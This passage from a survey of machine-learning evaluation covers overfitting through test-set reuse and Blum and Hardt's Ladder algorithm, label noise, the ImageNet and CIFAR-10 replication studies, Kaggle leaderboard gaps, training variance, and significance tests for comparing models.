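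1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers. Each list gets about 5,000 questions right, give or take 50.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%. There will be about 500 of them, and on average they will have 5,040 right answers.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

Each list that survives the second step is right on a given question about 50.4% of the time, but a majority vote among 500 such lists is right about 57% of the time. On questions outside the leaderboard, the final list would still be right only half the time. Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions. Rounding the published scores helps only if the rounding is coarser than about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one point here. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, rounded to a thousandth of a point.

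Researchers can overfit to a test set by accident when they use it to check findings before building a model. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 variables, none related to the outcome. The analyst picked variables that correlated with the outcome in the training data, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the test data, and combined 500 of them into a model. The model's accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no model could have a true accuracy above 50%.

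Adaptive reuse of a test set greatly increases the number of test cases that a guarantee requires. When the models are fixed in advance, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that it grows in direct proportion to the number of models if each new model can depend on exact earlier scores. Adding carefully chosen random noise to the scores reduces the growth to roughly the square root of the number of models, because the noise hides the influence of any single test case and makes it harder to work out what the test set contains.

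A counting argument shows why less feedback means more reliable scores. If everything a team has learned from the test set fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories and therefore at most $2^b$ models that the team might submit next. Hoeffding's bound applies to each of these possible models, because the list of possibilities doesn't depend on the test set. The chance that the next score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is then at most

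$$2\cdot 2^{b}\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

An exact score on 10,000 cases contains about 13 bits of information, while an answer of only "better" or "not better" contains one. After 99 earlier submissions, the margin is about 21 points with exact scores and about 6 points with one-bit answers.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, limits what a leaderboard reveals. The organizer chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point. For each new model, the algorithm computes the error on the test set. If this error is more than $\eta$ below the best published error so far, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old best again, and the team learns only that its model did not improve on that error by more than $\eta$.

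An error rate that starts at or below 100% can fall by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times. A long series of submissions therefore produces few new numbers, and a short description of when they appeared and what they were covers the entire history. The counting argument then leads to a guarantee. Let $R_t$ be the error on display after submission $t$. With high probability,

$$\max_{t\le k}\Big|\min_{i\le t}R(f_i)-R_t\Big|\;\le\; O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\Big)^{1/3}\right)$$

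The displayed error stays close to the lowest expected error among all models submitted so far, however the teams use the feedback. The guarantee does not cover models that did not set a record. To rank several teams, an organizer can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each team.

The next table compares the guaranteed margins for 10,000 test cases at 95% confidence. The middle row comes from the counting argument, and the last row comes from the inequality in Blum and Hardt's proof, using the most favorable step size.

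| What teams see before they build the next model | 100 models | 1,000 models | 1,000,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 points | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Every exact score | 21 points | 68 points | No guarantee |
| The Ladder's output | 15 points | 16 points | 19 points |

The Ladder's 15-point margin hardly grows with the number of submissions, but it is far too wide to separate real competitors. Worst-case guarantees like these are also pessimistic. The attack with 1,000 random lists gained about 7 points from exact scores, well short of the worst case of 68. *Climbing a shaky ladder* narrowed the Ladder's margin in 2017 with a later version of the algorithm.

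The experiments give a better idea of the Ladder's practical value. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size, requiring a new model to beat the previous best by more than one standard error in a paired comparison. Under an attack with random answers, this version showed only a small bias, because each new record makes the next one harder to set by luck. They also reran the photo-quality contest, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does no harm in an ordinary contest, but not that this contest needed it.

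Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may unknowingly protect themselves by responding only when a model clearly beats the previous best, as though a Ladder were in place. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation for the limited harm, that similarity between models reduces the effect of reusing a test set. A third explanation is that a test with many possible answers is harder to exploit than a yes-or-no test, a result reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). The next section covers new test sets for image classifiers, which provide direct evidence.

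The Ladder's protection weakens when one team controls several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The protection also weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, since a model can set a record under one weighting of the criteria but not another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test data needed still grow only with $\log k$ when the number of criteria is fixed, but grow with $\sqrt{k}$ once the number of criteria reaches a multiple of $\log k$.

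Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two existing models. One leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. The other published the results on each criterion for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all criteria. In 49% of trials with the first leaderboard and 95% with the second, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused half of the data but not on fresh data. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. A person is unlikely to submit 32,768 random rules by hand, but automated research agents can test many candidates. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes giving such agents only accept-or-reject decisions and dividing the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of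 decisions.

### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that the answers in the test set are correct, but people label many test sets, and people make mistakes. Benchmark designers often collect several labels per case and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, for comparing two models on yes-or-no questions, a designer with a large enough budget is usually more likely to find the better model by buying one label each for more cases than several labels each for fewer cases.

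If each label is right with probability $q$, independently of the models, wrong labels multiply the gap between two models by $2q-1$. When labels are right 80% of the time, a true gap of 1 point therefore appears as 0.6 points. A majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap to about 0.79 points, or 1.32 times as much. Spending the same money on three times as many cases helps more, because it divides the standard error by $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. For models A and B from the earlier example, 10,000 cases would give a gap of 2.5 standard errors with three labels each and 3.2 with perfect labels, while 30,000 cases with one label each would give 3.3.

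This calculation explains the result but doesn't prove it, because the chance of picking the wrong model depends on more than the standard error. Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a rare error falls as the sample grows. The proof covers large budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exceptions for small budgets. It is still unknown whether the result holds for questions with more than two possible answers, so the result doesn't settle how to label a benchmark like ImageNet.

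The advice is also limited to ranking models. With labels that are 80% accurate, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 68%, so anyone who needs the true accuracy needs better labels. Collecting several labels per case may also make sense when cases are expensive, as with medical scans.

Noise can even reverse the order of two models. Only the cases on which they disagree affect the gap. Let $p_b$ be the share of cases on which only the better model is right, and $p_w$ the share on which only the worse model is right. If the labels have accuracy $q_b$ on the first group and $q_w$ on the second, the expected gap is

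$$(2q_b-1)\,p_b-(2q_w-1)\,p_w$$

The worse model can come out ahead only if labels are wrong more often where the better model is right. Suppose A alone is right on 5.5% of cases and B alone on 4.5%. If the labels are 70% accurate where A alone is right and 90% accurate where B alone is right, B leads by 1.4 points, and adding more cases only makes the wrong answer look more certain. This could happen if B had trained on part of the test set and learned its labeling mistakes. Collecting several labels per case and using the majority helps, but A would need eleven labels per case to regain the lead. If most annotators make the same mistake on a case, extra labels from the same group only reinforce it.

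Dorner and Hardt consider such patterns unusual, because the cases a better model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. This is plausible for models that learn from accurate data, but less so when all the models learn from labels by the same annotators who labeled the test.

### New cases from a different source

Every result in this section assumes that new cases come from the same source as the test cases. Most also assume that the test cases are independent. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker conditions can sometimes replace independence, for example in data that follow a stable pattern over time. Ignoring dependence can make a test look much more precise than it is. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as the ones developers usually report. The theory also does not account for chance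 variation in training.

A change of source is a more basic problem, because no amount of test data can correct for it. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's photographs show daylight scenes and the rest show night scenes. Model A is right on 90% of the daylight photographs and 40% of the night ones, or 80% overall. Model B is right on 85% and 55%, or 79% overall. With enough photographs, the benchmark would leave little doubt that A is better on this mixture. But B would be better for a user whose photographs are half daylight and half night, because it would be right 70% of the time and A 65%.

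## Testing image classifiers again on new images and new labels

By 2018, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images, and the theory of adaptive reuse gives reason to doubt the resulting scores. Since 2019, several groups have checked directly by testing the finished models, unchanged, on images that nobody had used before. Others have kept the old images but corrected the labels. Most of the models they tested date from 2012 to 2020, so the accuracies below are historical.

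### Rebuilding two test sets

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two members of the team did the labeling that students had done for the originals.

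For ImageNet, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They then showed grids of 48 candidate images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's "selection frequency" is the share of workers who selected it. The team chose 10,000 new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images in each category.

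Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows some of the results, counting only a model's top prediction for each image.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
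| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

These are large losses. With five guesses allowed per image, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The CIFAR-10 leader lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. But the order of the models hardly changed. PNASNet lost first place on ImageNet to a model that had been only 0.4 points behind it, and their scores on the new images were equal to the nearest tenth of a point.

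### Why a slope above 1 speaks against overfitting

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts. Let $\hat{R}(f)$ and $\hat{R}'(f)$ be a model's error rates on the old and new test sets, and let $R(f)$ and $R'(f)$ be its expected errors on the sources of those two sets. Then

$$\hat{R}'(f)-\hat{R}(f)=\underbrace{R(f)-\hat{R}(f)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{R'(f)-R(f)}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{\hat{R}'(f)-R'(f)}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

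The adaptivity gap is the amount by which reuse of the old test set has raised the model's score on it. The distribution gap comes from any systematic difference between the old and new images, and the sampling gap comes from chance in drawing the new ones. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point at most, so the other two gaps must explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNet.

Nobody can separate those two gaps for a single model, but a comparison of many models helps. Researchers built the later models after seeing more results on the old test set, so the later models had more opportunity to overfit to it. If they had done so, part of their lead over earlier models would disappear on new images. A one-point gain on the old test would then bring less than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The new accuracies, in percent, lie close to these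 lines:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

The gap between AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom in 2012, and PNASNet, from 2018, illustrates the ImageNet slope. PNASNet was 26.4 points ahead on the old images and 28.2 points ahead on the new ones.

A slope above 1 may look as if better models cope better with change, but harder images can produce it by themselves. Recht and colleagues illustrate this by giving each model a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a model's accuracy is

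$$a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose the new images have a higher average difficulty and nothing else changes. AlexNet's fall from 56.5% to 44.0% then implies that PNASNet should fall from 82.9% to about 73.7%, which corresponds to a slope of 1.13 between the two. PNASNet in fact fell to 72.2%. The extra 1.5 points could be mild overfitting, or the difficulty of the new images could vary more. The slope therefore counts strongly against the idea that years of progress were an illusion, but it can't rule out a small adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues add that it would also miss overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

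"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes most of the drop in accuracy on its new test set to how the images were chosen. The researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. One used images that at least 70% of workers had selected as belonging to their category, and the other used the ten most frequently selected images in each category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first and 2.1 points higher on the second, while it was 11.8 points lower on the main replication. All three new sets contained correctly labeled Flickr photographs that most workers had selected, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points among them, as much as the whole spread among the convolutional networks tested that came after AlexNet.

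### A hidden bias in the replication

The main replication was supposed to match the original images in selection frequency, so its difficulty needs another explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the difficulty to noise in the matching. They compare the problem to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of ordinary coins. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the ordinary coins that landed heads every time, the two groups have identical records. But the ordinary coins were just lucky, and about half of their next flips will be tails.

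Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would select an image as an example of a category. Flickr search results include many poor examples, so a candidate with a high measured selection frequency was often a mediocre image that an unusually large share of its ten workers happened to select. An ImageNet image with the same measured frequency was more likely to be a good example, because it had already passed the original selection.

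Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of this effect in a simplified case. Let $n$ be the number of workers per image, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be two numbers that describe how true selection frequencies vary among the Flickr candidates. The replicated set is then a mixture. A share of

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

has the same selection frequencies as ImageNet, and the rest has those of the unfiltered candidates. With ten workers and $\alpha=\beta=2$, about 29% of the new set would be no better than unfiltered search results. More workers would reduce this share, but no finite number would remove it. The original data show the same pattern: when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

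They also asked 40 new workers to judge each image. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. The new workers' averages were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the old images now had the higher average. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones on these better measurements reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. A statistical model that also corrected for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

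After this correction, the slope for ImageNet fell to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so later models no longer gain clearly more on the new images than on the old. If the two test sets are equally difficult, one would expect a slope of 1 without growing overfitting, but the margin allows a slope as low as 0.92. In that case, about 2 of the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet would be false progress. But the drop that overfitting might have to explain is now much smaller, at 3.6 points, and part of it may come from further differences in how the images were selected. For example, the old images had satisfied two groups of workers several years apart, while the new ones had satisfied only the later group.

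The correction doesn't make the original accuracies a reliable guide to how the models would do on other photographs. A modest change in how clearly images show their category was enough to lower the models' accuracy by about eight percentage points.

### Kaggle contests as a cleaner test of reuse

Kaggle's prediction contests let researchers study overfitting without collecting new data. Kaggle normally splits the test cases at random into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public scores during the contest, but the private scores, which decide the winner, appear only at the end. Since the two parts come from the same source, they should have no distribution gap. If public scores are consistently better than private ones, the likely cause is adaptive reuse.

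*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests that used accuracy, the average difference between the two scores in each contest was usually within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The largest of these contests had more than 35,000 submissions. Worst-case theory would allow far larger differences.

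Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test data. In one, the organizers confirmed that the public and private parts were not a simple random split. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

The top 10% of submissions, which teams had probably tuned the most, showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually small. In a contest to predict customers' insurance purchases, the leading public scores were too high by about one point, which is harmless for most purposes but could decide first place.

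Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because sampling noise alone can reorder teams with nearly equal scores. But deliberate tuning can also change the order, as it did in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team in first place on the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and fell to eighth in the final ranking. When researchers resampled the test data, they found that the winner's place was secure but the teams in second and third could have swapped.

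More recent contests show a similar overall pattern. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together during a contest, though both can vary considerably.

### Larger changes in the images

Recht and colleagues tried to keep the source of the images the same, while Shirali and Hardt (2023) changed it on purpose. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, they built LAIONet, a version of ImageNet drawn from 400 million web images with accompanying text. They selected images by their text alone, requiring it to contain the name of an ImageNet category and to resemble the category's definition. LAIONet contains 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

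Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet when every category had equal weight, as in ImageNet. Weighting each category by how often it appeared in LAIONet reduced accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, partly because the models did worse on more common objects. The LAIONet images did not seem harder in general, since CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had nearly the same accuracy on both datasets. However, CLIP's training may have given it an advantage on LAIONet.

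Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to how people chose the images. ImageNet's workers saw each picture before accepting it, so they could favor typical views of an object. A caption contains much less information than a picture, so selecting by caption preserves more of the natural variety. In nearly two-thirds of categories, LAIONet's images were significantly less similar to one another than ImageNet's, and the models did worse where the variety was greater. The replication by Recht and colleagues supports this explanation, because the images that workers selected less often were more like those in LAIONet.

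For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people take new photographs. Workers photographed household objects with the room, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet. On these shared categories, six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy still tended to do better.

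Unusual angles and backgrounds explain only part of the drop. Borji (2021) points out in *Contemplating real-world object classification* that ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, while many ObjectNet scenes contain several. A model might name another object in the scene and be marked wrong. Borji drew boxes around the intended objects in 18,574 images and gave the models only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than in the results that Barbu and colleagues had published. For bananas, one of the most extreme cases, it rose from 27% to 70%. A large gap remained overall, but the original figure combined the difficulty of recognizing an object in an unusual position with the difficulty of working out which object to name.

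### Correcting the labels

A test can also be repeated with new labels. ImageNet counts only one label as correct for each photograph, even if it shows a desk with a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet categories. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues collected the top predictions of 72 models on about 40,000 images, half from the original test set and half from the replication. Three members of the team then marked each of the 182,597 distinct predictions as right or wrong.

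They found that 18.2% of the original images had more than one correct label. Some showed several objects. One of these was officially labeled "picket fence", although a bride's gown and a groom's suit were much more prominent. Other images belonged to overlapping categories, such as "African elephant" and "tusker", which covers any animal with visible tusks. A few were ambiguous. For example, a photograph may not show whether a shore belongs to a lake or the sea.

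Accepting any correct label raised the models' accuracy by a median of 8.9 points but changed their order little. Even with the new labels, the models lost 5 to 8 points on the replicated test set. Five trained people scored within one point of their accuracy on the original one. This suggests that the new images were harder for the models but not for people, although all five people were members of the research team and had practiced extensively.

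In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) relabeled the original test images. Their new label set, called ReaL, allows several answers per image and leaves out some ambiguous images. They found that accuracy on the old and new labels still rose together, but the connection had weakened over time, and the gains of recent models were substantially smaller under the new labels. Some models agreed with the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did.

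One possible reason is that models can learn the habits of annotators. If annotators usually labeled a laptop on a desk as "desk", a model could raise its score by learning that preference without getting better at recognizing laptops or desks. Such gains matter little when models differ by 20 points, but they matter more near the top of a mature leaderboard, where differences are small and many of the answers still marked wrong are disputes about labels. This may be why Shankar and colleagues found an almost perfect linear relationship between the old and new accuracies across a wide range of models, while Beyer and colleagues saw the relationship weaken among newer models.

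Corrected labels can become outdated too. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) suggests that ReaL may favor certain models, because models from before 2020 helped decide which images needed new labels. A later model could be marked wrong for a correct answer that no earlier model had proposed. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the remaining errors of a few top models, when the best models had more than 97% accuracy on an earlier set of multiple labels. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct, but about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

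### Dog breeds and five guesses

Even with perfect labels, the organizers of a benchmark must choose which categories to test. The organizers of the ImageNet competition first drew 1,000 categories at random from more than 5,000, with small adjustments. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the organizers later added 90 dog breeds so that models would have to make finer distinctions. Shankar and colleagues count 118 dog categories among the 1,000.

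Every category has 50 test images, so the dog categories determine 11.8% of a model's score. A model that is 3.4 percentage points better than a rival at telling breeds apart, and equally good at everything else, gains 0.4 points overall, the same size as PNASNet's original lead over NASNet. A lead gained this way would not matter to someone who wants to sort photographs of furniture.

The choice of categories also affects comparisons between models and people. The five people in the experiment by Shankar and colleagues were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of 2015, the year when claims that models had surpassed humans on ImageNet first appeared. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. People made more of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds, so they would have compared better with the models on a benchmark with fewer dogs. On the 590 categories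 of inanimate objects, the best person was right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the best model.

The competition's official measure added another distortion. Because an image might show several things, the organizers let each model make five guesses and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph of a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer" along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full credit. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, although its answers describe the scene much better.

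Allowing five guesses can also make fine distinctions unnecessary. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model that recognizes a turtle can list all five and be certain to be marked correct. Shankar and colleagues found that the five-guess measure overstated accuracy by a median of 7.4 percentage points compared with accuracy on their corrected labels, while the one-guess measure understated it. Switching between the two measures caused relatively few changes in rank.

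### How far the order holds

ImageNet rankings become less reliable as the test images change more. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* compared models' ImageNet accuracy with their accuracy on three altered versions of the test. The correlation was 0.86 for sketches, 0.82 for artistic renditions and 0.81 for natural photographs that models find especially difficult. A correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation between models unexplained, so models with similar ImageNet scores can rank in a different order on the altered test.

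Small leads are the least reliable part of the ranking, even when the images change little. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) tests whether small improvements carry over to the ReaL labels, the replicated test set and several altered versions of ImageNet. The models in that study learned from images without labels, a method that became common only after most of the classifiers in the 2019 replication had been developed.

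The evidence is much stronger for large leads. The order of models stayed mostly the same on new photographs from Flickr, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that it also held on LAIONet. AlexNet remained far behind the models of 2018 on every test that included both. Someone choosing between two trained models for ordinary photographs therefore has good reason to prefer one that leads by several points on ImageNet, but should measure its accuracy again on the photographs it will classify. These tests don't show whether the learning algorithm behind that model would also do better after training on different images, which requires retraining experiments such as ImageNot.

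## Retraining experiments and the choice of a learning algorithm

Many engineers want to know which learning algorithm to train on their own data. To answer that, researchers have to rerun each algorithm with different random choices, different settings or entirely different data.

### One model and the average of many

An algorithm's expected error is its average error over training sets and chance events in training. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) also averages over the choice of settings, because both people and search programs choose settings partly by chance.

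The best model can come from a worse algorithm because more people tried that algorithm. Suppose ten teams use algorithm A, whose models have an expected error of 17% on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. One team uses algorithm B, whose models average 16.5% with the same standard deviation. The best of the ten A models will typically have an expected error of about 15.5%, so A will probably take first place even though B is better on average.

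### How much luck there is in training

The example assumes that models from one algorithm differ a lot in quality. To check this, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of the training images. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

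Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Those networks had happened to get more of the images in the first half right, but they were hardly better at recognizing images in general.

Errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one image right and 60.7% got another right. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. With independent errors, the variance of the test score between runs would be

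$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in quality between the networks. By subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance, Jordan estimated that the networks' expected errors have a standard deviation of 0.033 points. The figure for a standard network on ImageNet was almost the same.

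Rerunning such an algorithm and keeping the best result is therefore nearly useless. One exception was the language model BERT-Large, which Jordan adapted to recognize paraphrases. Its expected error had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across runs, compared with 0.2 points for the smaller BERT-Base, so some BERT-Large runs really were much better. Differences between runs also grew when the test images were unlike the training images. On sketches of ImageNet objects, the standard deviation was 0.26 points, more than seven times as large as on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

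Jordan never changed the training data. Bouthillier and colleagues changed the data, the seeds and the tuning one at a time on five tasks, including image classification, language tasks and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. Resampling the data caused the most variation in scores. Random starting values generally caused less than half as much variance, and repeated tuning caused about as much as the starting values. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

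Much of the large effect of resampling is luck in testing, as in Jordan's experiment. Each resample changed the test cases as well as the training cases, and the spread was close to what a limited number of test cases would produce by itself. The spread is therefore weak evidence of how much the models' quality depends on the training set.

Running an algorithm many times with one choice of settings also gives a less precise average than it seems to, because all the runs share whatever was lucky or unlucky about those settings. If the scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ runs has variance

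$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of even a thousand runs is no more precise than the average of two independent ones. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, changing only the starting values, a common practice, gave at most about the precision of two fully independent runs. Changing everything except the settings gave the precision of between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Doing this for 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when they also repeated the tuning each time.

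### Gains that come from tuning

Tuning can also favor one side of a comparison. Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and changing the settings of either one varies its accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new method and 5 for the old one will typically find the new one about 1.1 points better. This advantage will recur on new data, but it comes from the extra search, and the old method would gain as much from the same effort.

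Several fields have found this pattern. As mentioned earlier, a carefully tuned older method outperformed newer recommender systems. Bouthillier and colleagues point to similar reversals in research on shrinking neural networks and on teaching networks to judge similarity. In language modeling, an older network design called the LSTM can beat more modern ones if researchers properly restrain it from memorizing its training data, according to work cited by Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*

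In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) showed by experiment how misleading unequal training can be. They took 16 networks trained on ImageNet, kept most of each network fixed, and trained only a simple classifier on top for each of 12 other image datasets. With networks downloaded from public collections, ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on the new datasets, and two families of networks, ResNets and DenseNets, looked consistently better than the rest. They then retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings, and the correlation rose to 0.99. The two families had looked better because of how their developers trained them. Four training choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but affected accuracy on the new datasets as much as the choice between the best and worst networks did.

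Giving every method the same number of trials is a reasonable but imperfect remedy. A method with ten settings to adjust needs more trials than one with two, and an established method may start from settings that people have refined for years.

### Which significance test to use

The right test depends on whether the claim concerns two models, two algorithms on one problem, or algorithms across many problems. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, reports that machine learning researchers rarely address comparisons of algorithms on one problem, and that contests such as ImageNet usually compare finished models.

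| Claim | What the researcher needs | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| One model is better than another | Both models' answers on one test set | McNemar's test |
| One algorithm is better on this problem | One training run of each | McNemar's test, which ignores luck in training |
| One algorithm is better on this problem | Ten training runs of each | 5×2 cross-validation test |
| One of two algorithms is better across problems | Scores on many datasets | Wilcoxon signed-ranks test |
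| Some of several algorithms are better across problems | Scores on many datasets | Friedman test, then pairwise comparisons |

McNemar's test is a form of the paired comparison described earlier. If model A alone is right on $a$ cases and model B alone on $b$, the test computes

$$\frac{(|a-b|-1)^2}{a+b}$$

If two models are equally good, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. With the 550 and 450 cases from the earlier example, it is 9.8.

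Dietterich compared five statistical tests by how often they found a difference between algorithms that were equally good. For algorithms that researchers can run just once, only McNemar's test had an acceptable false alarm rate. Dietterich advised against the popular method of splitting the data at random many times and applying an ordinary t test to the results. The training sets in different splits share most of their cases, so the test counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

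If researchers can afford ten runs, Dietterich recommends the 5×2 cross-validation test, which is slightly better at detecting real differences and directly measures variation due to the training set. The researcher splits the data into halves, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. Doing this with five different splits gives ten differences in error. If $d_{i1}$ and $d_{i2}$ are the two differences from split $i$, the statistic is

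$$t=\frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(d_{i1}-d_{i2})^2}}$$

and a value beyond 2.57 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For example, if the first difference is 2 points and the halves of every split disagree by 1 point, $t$ is 2.83. One drawback is that every run uses only half of the data, and an algorithm that does well with 5,000 cases may fall behind with 10,000.

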